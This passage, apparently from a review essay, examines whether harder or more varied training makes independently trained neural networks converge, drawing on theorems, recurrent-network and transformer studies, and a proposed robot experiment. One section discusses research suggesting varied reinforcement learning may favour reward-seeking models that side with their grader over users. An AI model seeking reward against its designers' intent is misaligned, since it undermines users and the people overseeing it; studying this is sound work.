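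Even the claim that adding tasks can't enlarge the set of acceptable controllers depends on how engineers define success. Suppose they accept any controller with an average error of at most 1%. A controller with a 2% error in braking fails if braking is the only task. If the engineers add steering and the controller does it perfectly, its average error falls to 1% and it passes. The set can't grow if each task has its own error limit, but training usually minimizes an average. Averaging is also why a few separating levels had so little effect in some of the maze games.

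### When single units have to match

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the principle into theorems about what happens inside networks. Each unit in their networks adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, such as the rectifier in the fly models, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The theorems compare the sums in two networks, A and B, before the nonlinear step. They use two standards of similarity:

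- Under *weak alignment*, a single linear map, plus constants, converts the activity of a layer in A into the activity of the corresponding layer in B, for every input in the task.
- Under *strong alignment*, each unit in A has a partner in B with the same activity, apart from a scale factor.

For example, two units in layer A might carry x and y, while two units in layer B carry x + y and x − y. The layers are weakly aligned, because adding and subtracting converts one pair into the other, but no unit in A matches a unit in B.

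The rectifier makes this difference matter. The table shows what the units pass on for two inputs.

| Input | A passes on | B passes on |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = −1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| x = 1, y = 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

A outputs the same numbers both times but B doesn't, so no rule can convert A's rectified activity into B's. If the next layer uses these units, the mismatch carries over into it. Two networks therefore can't mix their units this way if they are weakly aligned both before and after a nonlinear step.

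This holds only for units that the network uses. A rectified unit counts as used if its sum is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and if the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. If a unit fails this test, the network could do without its nonlinear step. Yamins and Nayebi measure the difficulty of a task by m, the smallest number of used units a layer needs to solve it to a given accuracy. Demanding higher accuracy can raise m but never lower it.

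The first theorem applies to a layer of d units that is weakly aligned with its counterpart in the other network, when the following layer is too:

share of A's units with a partner in B ≥ m/d.

In a layer of 100 units, a task with m = 80 guarantees that at least 80 units have partners, while a task with m = 5 guarantees only five. The true number can be higher, because every unit that A uses must have a partner. If A uses 40 units for a task that needs five, all 40 have partners.

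Real networks are never perfectly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. As the errors in weak alignment shrink toward zero, the units that the task requires come arbitrarily close to matching.

### How agreement spreads backward

The first theorem assumes weak alignment, which is much of what the contravariance principle is supposed to explain. A second result assumes it only at the last layer, where any two networks that produce the same outputs are weakly aligned.

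Each output is a weighted sum of the activations of the units in the previous layer. If neither network has redundant units, there is almost always only one way to write a given output as such a sum, apart from the order and scale of the units, so the units in that layer must match in both networks. The same argument applies to the layer before that, and so on toward the input. Yamins and Nayebi call this *zippering*.

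The exceptions involve groups of layers that cancel each other out. Weights chosen at random would almost never produce such a group. Trained weights are not random, and Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that training could in principle favor the exceptions, but they see no reason to expect it.

When the outputs match only approximately, the guarantee weakens with each step back:

share of matching units ≥ 1 − e² × (L₁ × L₂ × …)² / ((1 − θ)² × d).

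Here e is the mismatch at the last layer, θ is how closely two units must agree to count as matching (1 is perfect), and each L limits how much the mismatch can grow in one step backward. If e is 0.1, θ is 0.9, every L is 2 and every layer has 100 units, the formula guarantees that at least 96% of the units match one step back, 84% two steps back and 36% three steps back. At four steps it guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi have not estimated these constants for real networks, so it isn't clear how far back the guarantee reaches in practice.

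The theorem also applies only to networks that give the same output for nearly every input, including the inputs they get wrong. The fly networks with inward and outward filters scored about equally well but made different mistakes, so the theorem doesn't rule out such a pair.

Yamins and Nayebi argue that modern networks can be minimal even though they have far more weights than they need, because m should be compared with the width of a layer, not with the total number of weights. A network can have many spare weights and still use most of its units. They also note that language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the added units are useful. The argument is reasonable for models trained on very broad data, though Yamins and Nayebi agree that someone has to measure m, for example by narrowing layers until performance drops. It is much less convincing for a large robot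 policy fine-tuned on two tasks with two bags, which probably needs only a small part of each layer to tell them apart.

### Matching units can depend on different features

Even if a network is minimal and its task is hard, the theorems don't determine which input feature it uses. They define alignment over the inputs that occur in the task, and equally sufficient features are, by definition, hard to tell apart on those inputs.

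In a harder version of the wheeled robot's task, the correct braking force follows a jagged curve with 50 bends as an obstacle gets closer, instead of rising in proportion to its closeness. A network with one hidden layer of rectified units needs at least 50 of them, one for each bend. If the layer has exactly 50, then m/d is 1 and the task is as hard as the layer allows. One copy of the network could still compute the whole curve from the infrared sensor, and another from apparent size. The two signals are equal in the training room, so all 50 units match between the copies. If the infrared sensor then sticks at zero, the first robot doesn't brake, but the second brakes as usual.

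The measure m therefore shows how many nonlinear units a task needs, but not whether the task rules out any of the candidate signals. Here m rose from zero to 50 while both signals remained possible. The matt black boxes ruled out the infrared sensor but left m at zero, because proportional braking needs no nonlinear units with or without the boxes.

Networks can also match because they learned the same shortcut. When each image contained both a digit and a vehicle, for example, every network relied on the digit. Huh and colleagues list three reasons models become more alike: they are trained on more tasks, they are larger, and they tend to find simple solutions. The third is the simplicity bias that made image networks follow color. If two models agree for that reason, their agreement is not evidence that they use the feature people intended.

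Huh and colleagues would reply that reliance on shortcuts decreases with scale. A shortcut that works on one dataset fails on others, so a model trained on enough varied data should be left with an accurate representation of the world's statistics. They limit this claim to models that are good at many tasks and accept that systems built for one purpose may keep using shortcuts. They also say that representations in robotics have not yet converged as those in vision and language have, partly because slow and expensive hardware limits the variety of training data.

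The extent of convergence elsewhere is also uncertain. Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models using pictures and their captions. For each item, they found the other items that each model treats as most similar, then calculated the share of these neighbors that two models had in common. Better language models agreed more with the image models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with a lot left to explain.

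### What an agent must be able to tell apart

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses a different set of theorems that start from behavior to show which distinctions an agent's memory must contain if the agent does well across a family of tasks. Each task is a bet on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. *Regret* here is the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent loses through bad bets.

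If an event has a 90% chance of happening, betting on it succeeds 90% of the time and betting against it 10%. The wrong bet has a regret of 1 − 0.1/0.9, or about 0.89. An agent with an average regret of 0.01 on such bets chooses the wrong side at most about 1.1% of the time.

The theorem about memory concerns situations that look the same but have different histories. Suppose the wheeled robot faces a screen, and a box may have slid behind it. The camera image is the same either way. Driving through the screen causes a bump 90% of the time if the box is there and 10% of the time if it isn't. A robot whose memory doesn't record the box has to bet the same way in both cases, so its regret averages at least 0.44 over the two. If cases like this make up a tenth of the evaluation, they add at least 0.044 to the robot's average regret. A robot with a lower average regret must therefore remember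 the box in at least some of them.

Nayebi also proves that if two agents both approach zero regret, and neither memory contains distinctions beyond those the bets require, then the two memories are the same except for how their states are labeled. This result requires the tests to be complete, meaning that for each distinction that matters, at least one bet exposes it.

More detailed questions can force an agent to represent more. A single yes-or-no bet requires it to know only whether an event is more likely than not. If it must also compare the event with lotteries that have different chances of winning, the event's probability can be estimated from its choices. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error in this estimate is at most 0.05. With one lottery, the bound is 0.5, which is too loose to be useful.

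These results support a limited form of the contravariance principle. Performing well restricts what an agent can ignore, but only among the distinctions that its tasks test. Nayebi states explicitly that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make other distinctions. For example, the wheeled robot wouldn't have to distinguish closeness from apparent size no matter how many more bets it made about identical boxes, but it would after a few bets about boxes of different sizes.

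### Fewer solutions may differ more

Even if a harder task removes some solutions, the ones that remain could be less alike than before. Paclet and Duprat (2026) raise this objection in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, a paper on how the nervous system controls movement. In their view, the number of solutions matters less than how different they are, since a few very different solutions provide more variety than many nearly identical ones.

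They distinguish *redundant* solutions, which are interchangeable and fail together, from *degenerate* ones, which do the same job in one context but behave differently in another. Their clearest example is a pair of nerve circuits that control chewing in a crab's stomach. Both circuits produce about the same rhythm. A hormone makes the rhythms diverge, but input from a sensory nerve affects both similarly. Someone who tried only the sensory input would have concluded that the circuits were equivalent. Conflict tests on controllers have the same weakness, because they can reveal only differences that appear under the conditions tested.

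Paclet and Duprat describe two opposite predictions about difficult movements. Under the contravariance principle, few combinations of nerve signals can produce a movement near the limit of what an arm can do, so those combinations should vary little. But such a movement may also require the whole circuit, including pathways that each contribute something different, in which case the combinations should vary widely. They propose to decide between these predictions with a simulated spinal circuit that controls an elbow. They would measure how much the signal combinations behind each movement vary, remove parts of the circuit and see which movements it can still produce. Nobody has reported the result of such a test.

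A small calculation shows that their objection could hold in principle. Suppose that eight out of ten training runs produce a robot that uses apparent size, one produces a robot that uses expansion, and one produces a robot that uses the infrared sensor. Two robots from separate runs then use different features 34% of the time. If the engineers add boxes of different sizes, which rules out apparent size, and the runs then split evenly between the other two features, two robots differ 50% of the time, even though there are fewer solutions.

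One reply is that the contravariance principle, as Yamins and Nayebi present it, is about how widely solutions are spread as well as how many there are. The set argument partly supports this version, because removing solutions can't increase the largest difference between any two of them. But as the calculation shows, the typical difference between two training runs, which is what an engineer with two copies would notice, can still increase. The theorems about matching units rule out such an increase only for minimal networks that already produce the same outputs.

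### Varied training may favor seeking reward

The more worrying possibility is that varied training does narrow the choice, but to a strategy nobody intended. If training removes every strategy that works in only some environments, it leaves those that work in all of them. In reinforcement learning, one such strategy is to work out what will earn reward and do that, whatever the designers wanted.

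*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

A simplified count illustrates the reason. Suppose training can reinforce successful behavior 1,000 times, divided evenly among the environments. With 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them is reinforced at most 100 times. With 500 environments, it is reinforced at most twice. A strategy that works in every environment can be reinforced up to 1,000 times in either case. With enough environments, it may overtake the tricks even if it starts out much rarer.

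An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very unlikely and still dominate after training if the training was varied enough. On a log-log plot of training variety against the initial probability of reward-seeking, a roughly straight line separated the cases where reward-seeking dominated from those where it didn't. The variety needed therefore grows roughly as a power of how rare reward-seeking is at the start.

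Training can reinforce a strategy only if it appears at least occasionally. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for how selection changes the average level of a trait. In one simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a separate trait was more common among good actions. The trait's frequency still changed during training, and the equation tracked the change closely. A trait that no action had at the start could not spread.

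Adding more environments of the same kind doesn't help with this problem, because seeking reward, unlike braking by apparent size, never loses points if it is done well. Whenever the reward and the designers' intention differ, training favors the agent that follows the reward. Engineers have to correct the reward so that training favors the agent that follows their intention.

The evidence that real models behave this way is mixed. Earlier in 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and used artificial documents to teach each one that its grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as its users, preferred something else. Versions with more reinforcement learning sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions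 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

The failed replication suggests that reinforcement learning won't always make a model seek reward. It doesn't show that the first result was wrong, because the two models and their training differ in many ways. Neither study tested the prediction directly, since both compared models with more and less reinforcement learning. A direct test would hold the amount of training fixed and change only how varied it is.

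## Networks trained on one task and on several: a test of the argument

Researchers can test the contravariance principle by training many networks from different seeds, making the task harder, and measuring whether the networks become more alike. Much of this work uses *recurrent networks*, which feed their activity back into themselves at every time step and so can retain information about earlier inputs. Neuroscientists use these networks to model brain circuits and have often analyzed a single trained network, assuming that others would be similar.

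### Solution types among 400 networks

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) checked that assumption in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* by training 400 small networks on each of three tasks. In one task, interval reproduction, the network receives two pulses and has to output a third after the same interval.

Some networks timed the two intervals with separate patterns of activity, while others used one pattern for both. In the second group, the first pulse started a countdown from the longest interval in training, and the second pulse set the countdown back so that it ended at the right moment. Both methods worked in training, but when the second pulse came later than it ever had there, the networks with a single countdown produced their output before that pulse arrived.

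Turner and colleagues counted the solutions by reducing each network's activity to a small diagram of states and transitions, then grouping the networks whose diagrams matched. Four types covered 93% of the networks trained to reproduce an interval, and four covered 88% of those trained to judge which of two intervals was longer. Solutions varied more in the third task, comparing the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay, where the eight most common types covered only 69% of the networks.

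The network's design affected which types appeared, as it did with the collision detectors. In interval reproduction, the most common type among 400 gated networks (GRUs) never occurred among the 400 plain ones.

Solutions varied much less on a fourth task, adding up one of two streams of numbers. This is the task on which Qian and Pehlevan's forty networks all learned the same mechanism. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the other three tasks allow more solutions because they require an informative output only at the end of a trial. If so, the variety depends on how much of a network's activity the task constrains, which is different from how hard the task is.

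*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports that networks trained on the same task with the same loss function developed different internal structures.

### Measuring variation at three levels

*Solution degeneracy* is the variation among networks that perform one task equally well. To find out what controls it, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks, with 50 seeds for each condition. They used four tasks:

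- Flip-flop memory: remember whether the last pulse on each input channel was positive or negative.
- Delayed discrimination: decide which of two pulses, separated by a delay, was larger.
- Sine wave generation: produce a wave of the requested frequency.
- Path integration: keep track of a position from speed and direction.

Training stopped soon after a network reached a low target error for the task, so the 50 networks in each condition performed about equally well. The researchers then compared the networks at three levels.

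To measure variation in behavior, they tested each network on trials twice as long as those in training or, in delayed discrimination, on trials with twice the delay. They then took the standard deviation of the 50 networks' errors.

For internal dynamics, they compared how activity changes from one moment to the next. A method called dynamical similarity analysis fits a matrix A to each network that predicts its next state from its recent ones. The distance between networks X and Y is then

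distance = the smallest value of ‖A_X − C A_Y C⁻¹‖,

where C can be any rotation or reflection. Two networks that go through the same cycle of activity using different units therefore have a distance of zero. As a check, Huang and colleagues split the activity of single networks in half and compared the halves. These distances were about a tenth of those between different networks, so the differences between networks were well above the noise.

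To compare weights, they measured the distance between the two networks' internal weight matrices. Because the numbering of units is arbitrary, they first renumbered one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible.

### What happened when the tasks got harder

Huang and colleagues made tasks harder in three ways. They added independent channels to all four tasks, so that a network had to do several copies of a task at once. For delayed discrimination, they also lengthened the delay and, separately, added an output for the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign. The table shows how these changes, and three others, affected the similarity between seeds.

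| Change | Internal dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Regularization | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The results for dynamics and behavior support the contravariance principle. The effect on dynamics and weights also appeared when the networks had to predict a chaotic system, and in a preliminary test with GRUs.

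However, the three kinds of difficulty have different effects. A longer delay separates solutions that a shorter one does not, because a slowly fading memory is good enough for a short delay but not for a long one. Extra channels mostly give the network more to do. They may make dynamics more alike, because more of the activity then consists of states that the task requires. For instance, a flip-flop network with n channels has to hold 2ⁿ different memories.

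Huang and colleagues' explanation for why the weights grew less alike involves *feature learning*, where a "feature" is a quantity the network computes internally, not one in its input. A network can solve an easy task by slightly adjusting the random internal responses it started with. A harder task requires larger changes to those responses, so the weights move farther from their starting values and can end up differing more between networks.

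To test this, the researchers varied the strength of feature learning with a setting that controls how much a network has to change to produce its output. With stronger feature learning, the networks' dynamics became more alike and their weights less alike, as with harder tasks. The effect on dynamics is similar to that in the wheeled robot's linear controller, where the seed mattered less when training changed the weights a lot relative to their starting values.

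Errors on longer trials, though, became more varied, and on three of the four tasks their average also rose. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the study, Huang and Rajan (2026) suggest that strong feature learning fits a network too closely to its training task and makes it oversensitive to new conditions.

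Larger networks normally do less feature learning, so Huang and colleagues kept the strength of feature learning roughly constant when they varied network size. Without that control, the widest flip-flop networks had more varied dynamics rather than less varied ones. The regularization penalties pushed networks toward fewer connections or simpler connection patterns.

Another result weakens the support for the principle. When the researchers compared activity at each moment, ignoring how it changes over time, harder tasks no longer made networks consistently more alike. They argue that this static measure misses what matters because recurrent networks compute through changes in activity over time. That is reasonable, but Yamins and Nayebi's theorems are about activity matching in this static sense, so the study supports the general idea better than it supports the theorems.

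### Why agreement inside a network may not carry over

The feature learning result shows that networks can have more similar dynamics and still behave less alike in new situations. This can happen for at least two reasons.

The comparison of dynamics used only trials from training. Two networks can follow the same path through every state they reach in those trials and still have different rules for states they never reach. In Turner and colleagues' study, for example, the two most common solutions to interval reproduction had similar activity throughout the trained intervals and differed only after the output pulse. A classifier that received only measurements from training trials tended to confuse them.

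The other is that similarity measures give most weight to the strongest patterns of activity, which may not be the ones that matter most for the output. Before comparing dynamics, Huang and colleagues kept only the patterns that accounted for 99% of the variance. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) optimized networks to remember a number with as little activity as possible, and found that the patterns with the most variance were not the ones with the most influence on the output. Ordinary training on this task doesn't produce such networks, so this mismatch is known to be possible but shouldn't be expected every time.

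The behavioral measure has a weakness too, because networks with the same overall error can make different mistakes. Suppose one wheeled robot uses its infrared sensor to decide when to brake, and another uses the apparent size of the box. In half of the test trials the infrared sensor doesn't work, and in the other half the boxes are an unusual size. Each robot fails half of the trials, so the standard deviation of their error rates is zero, even though exactly one of them fails on each trial.

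### Fewer solutions or a stronger preference

The contravariance principle is about which solutions exist, whereas comparing networks trained from different random seeds measures which solutions training finds. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, for example, regularization made networks more alike although the task stayed the same. All the old solutions still performed the task, but the penalty made training favor some of them.

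Agreement between seeds can therefore be a poor measure of how many solutions there are. Standard networks trained on flip-flop memory, for example, agree closely. They give each combination of remembered pulses its own stable resting state, and with three channels these eight states form the corners of a cube. When Qian and Pehlevan penalized resemblance to earlier networks, they got networks that stored the same memories in continuing oscillations instead. The outputs were slightly less accurate, so these solutions were not quite equally good, but training with hundreds more ordinary seeds might never have produced them.

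Their 2026 paper analyzes a similar case mathematically. The network receives a number and has to reproduce it after a delay, and nothing constrains the output before or after that moment. A vast range of networks can do this, but gradient descent from small starting weights ends near the solution with the smallest weights, which holds the number in a single persistent pattern. Another solution passes the number along a chain of patterns and amplifies it in time for the output. It needs larger weights but less total activity, which could matter to a brain that has to save energy.

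A harder task could thus make networks trained from different seeds more alike by removing solutions, or by strengthening an existing preference. Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks also cause stronger feature learning, so the second explanation is plausible for at least part of their result. Qian and Pehlevan suggest separating the two explanations by training networks on several tasks with a penalty for similarity and seeing whether alternative solutions become harder to find. They have not reported such a test.

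### Seven tasks about the same cities

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) tested Huh and colleagues' multitask scaling hypothesis. The tasks were seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them, the compass direction from one to another, or the area of the triangle formed by three. Small transformers received only a randomly assigned ID number for each city, not its coordinates. To answer well, a network had to work out from the training examples where the cities were.

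Park compared networks using *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). For each network, the method computes the similarity between its activity for city i and its activity for city j, after subtracting the average activity over all cities. This gives one table of numbers, K, for the first network and another, L, for the second. Then

CKA = sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(sum of Kᵢⱼ² × sum of Lᵢⱼ²).

CKA is 1 if the two networks arrange the cities in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the arrangements have nothing in common. If each network represented a city by a single number, CKA would be the square of the ordinary correlation between the two sets of numbers. For three cities, the values (−1, 0, 1) and (−2, 0, 2) would give a CKA of 1, while (−1, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 0) would give 0.25.

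Networks trained on one task arranged the cities quite differently depending on the task. Training on distance produced thread-like shapes, and training on compass directions produced separate clusters. Average CKA between some pairs of tasks was as low as 0.48. After training on two tasks, every such average in Park's main comparison was above 0.84.

Some of those pairs had a task in common, which could explain part of the similarity. Park therefore also compared only networks with no task in common. Their similarity rose sharply from one task to two and then leveled off near 0.85 in the later layers. Variation between seeds fell as well, and networks trained on the same two tasks from different seeds scored at least 0.89. (Park left out one task, judging whether two line segments cross, from the single-task averages because no network learned it alone. Networks learned it easily alongside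 any other task.)

Every network trained on 42 million examples in total, regardless of the number of tasks, so a network with two tasks had half as many examples of each. Extra training therefore can't explain the change, which is good evidence that the variety of tasks itself made the networks more alike.

The result arose partly because all seven tasks depend on the same two coordinates. A network trained on angles and one trained on perimeters have no task in common, but both need the cities' locations. The result might not hold for tasks that need unrelated information.

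### A task that kept new cities separate

Park then tested whether a network trained on all seven tasks could learn about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean, collectively called Atlantis. Park trained it further on questions about these cities from only one task, mixed with some of the old examples. If the network used a single map for all the tasks, learning the new cities' locations from one task should have helped with the others.

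For angles, the network improved on Atlantis questions of every kind, but for distances it could use the new cities only in distance questions. The networks trained only on distances had also resembled the other single-task networks least.

Training on two tasks at once made the problem clearer. Park expected a network trained this way to do as well on each kind of question as one trained on only the better of the two tasks. Networks trained on pairs that included distance tended to do worse than that, so the distance questions were harmful. A linear readout trained on the old cities also misplaced the new ones, with errors nearly ten times as large as after training on pairs without distance. A network trained with Atlantis from the start placed these cities as accurately as any others, so their location did not cause the errors. A network with about four times as many parameters had the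 same trouble with distance.

Park suggests that training on distance stores new cities in a part of the network's activity that the other tasks don't use, but the evidence is correlational and the mechanism is unknown. In any case, high CKA between networks, or a neat map inside one, doesn't guarantee that the effects of new training will carry over to every task that seems to depend on the map.

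### Weaker agreement in a follow-up

*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) found much less agreement. Its transformers computed properties of permutations (orderings of the numbers from 1 to n), such as how often a number is followed by a smaller one.

Pairs of networks trained on one property each had an average CKA of 0.14 if the two properties were mathematically related and 0.09 if they weren't. When each network was trained on four properties, with none in common, the averages were between 0.27 and 0.36. Training on more tasks seems to have made the networks more alike, but the averages stayed far below Park's 0.85. Increasing the number of related properties between two networks had no consistent effect.

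The two studies are hard to compare. Each of Meng and colleagues' networks trained on about 1.3 million examples, compared with 42 million for Park's. Some of Meng and colleagues' networks may not have mastered their tasks, and the contravariance argument applies only to networks that solve all their tasks. In a parallel experiment with whole numbers, accuracy on addition fell from 86% to 35% when the number of tasks rose from 8 to 16 while total training stayed the same. The properties of a permutation may also have less in common than questions about one map do.

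CKA can also miss a similarity if the networks' responses are compared on the wrong inputs. For some pairs of related properties, one property of a permutation always equals the other property of its inverse. When Meng and colleagues gave one network a permutation and the other its inverse, similarity rose for each such pair, which shows that the networks had learned related computations that the standard comparison partly hid.

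The choice of training tasks could matter more than their number. After training on eight tasks with whole numbers, a transformer learned from twenty examples to subtract one from a number with 72% accuracy. When the training left out the task of adding one, accuracy was 17%. When the training covered sixteen tasks, including adding one, accuracy was 21%, or 36% with twice as much training.

Even when trained on only one task, networks can perform equally well but have different representations. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports that small image networks with matched accuracy but different training histories still had different representations, as measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), after 50,000 more steps of shared training. The representations might converge eventually, and the networks and images were very simple.

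### An experiment on input features

None of these studies shows which of several redundant input features a network uses, because their tasks contain few redundant features. In Huang and colleagues' tasks, each channel carries information that no other channel provides. In Park's, the only clue to a city's identity is its ID number. The networks differ in how they process the input, not in which signals they rely on. The collision detectors provide a closer test, since both solutions persisted when a rotating background was added, but that was only one added demand.

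A more direct experiment could use a simulated version of the wheeled robot. Its controller would receive an infrared reading, apparent size, rate of expansion and height in the image, each of which indicates the correct braking force in the original room. Researchers would first train controllers on each signal alone to measure how quickly they learn from it, then rescale the signals until all four are about equally easy to learn from. Otherwise, controllers might rely on the same signal whatever the seed, leaving no variation between seeds to reduce.

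They would then train 200 controllers with different seeds in the original room, and 200 more for each of these changes, made one at a time:

| Change | Kind of demand | Signal it makes unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| More practice in the same room | None | None |
| A horn that sounds twice as loud as the robot brakes | Work | None |
| A braking force that follows a jagged curve | Work | None |
| Matt black boxes | Separation | Infrared reading |
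| Boxes of several sizes | Separation | Apparent size |
| Several driving speeds | Separation | Rate of expansion |
| Boxes hanging from the ceiling | Separation | Height in the image |

Controllers should reach the same accuracy in every condition. Otherwise, those trained on harder tasks might look more varied only because some hadn't finished learning. When the researchers add a task, they can't keep both the number of examples per task and the total amount of training fixed, so they would need to run each comparison twice, once with each held fixed.

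After training, the tester would run conflict tests on each controller by changing one signal, leaving the other three at their values for the true distance, and recording how much the braking changes. In a linear controller, this gives the weight on each signal. A deep network can combine signals in more complicated ways, so the tests should also change signals in pairs and cover many distances.

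With 200 seeds per condition, the researchers would have an 87% chance of seeing a solution at least once if it occurs in 1% of runs. They could estimate the frequency of a solution that occurs in half of runs to within about seven percentage points. The eight conditions would need 1,600 controllers. If each took 40 minutes to train, like the simplified maze agents, one full set would take about 1,070 GPU hours, compared with the 68,000 that Huang and colleagues estimate for their study.

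If difficulty itself narrows the choice of feature, the horn and the jagged curve should make controllers trained from different seeds rely on more similar signals. If only separation narrows it, these two changes should have no more effect than extra practice, and each of the other four should stop controllers from relying on the signal it makes unreliable.

A positive result for the horn or the jagged curve would need one more check, because the added work might strengthen feature learning. The starting weights would then matter less, and controllers trained from different seeds would all learn whichever signal was slightly easier, even though the task had not ruled out the other signals. To test for this, the researchers could scale up a different signal to make it easier to learn, then repeat the training. If the controllers all switched to that signal, their earlier agreement came from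 a bias in training, not from the demands of the task.

The researchers could also calculate CKA and the distance between dynamics for every pair of controllers, using only situations from training. If pairs that look nearly identical by these measures disagree in the conflict tests as often as other pairs do, engineers shouldn't use such measures to check which sensor a robot relies on.
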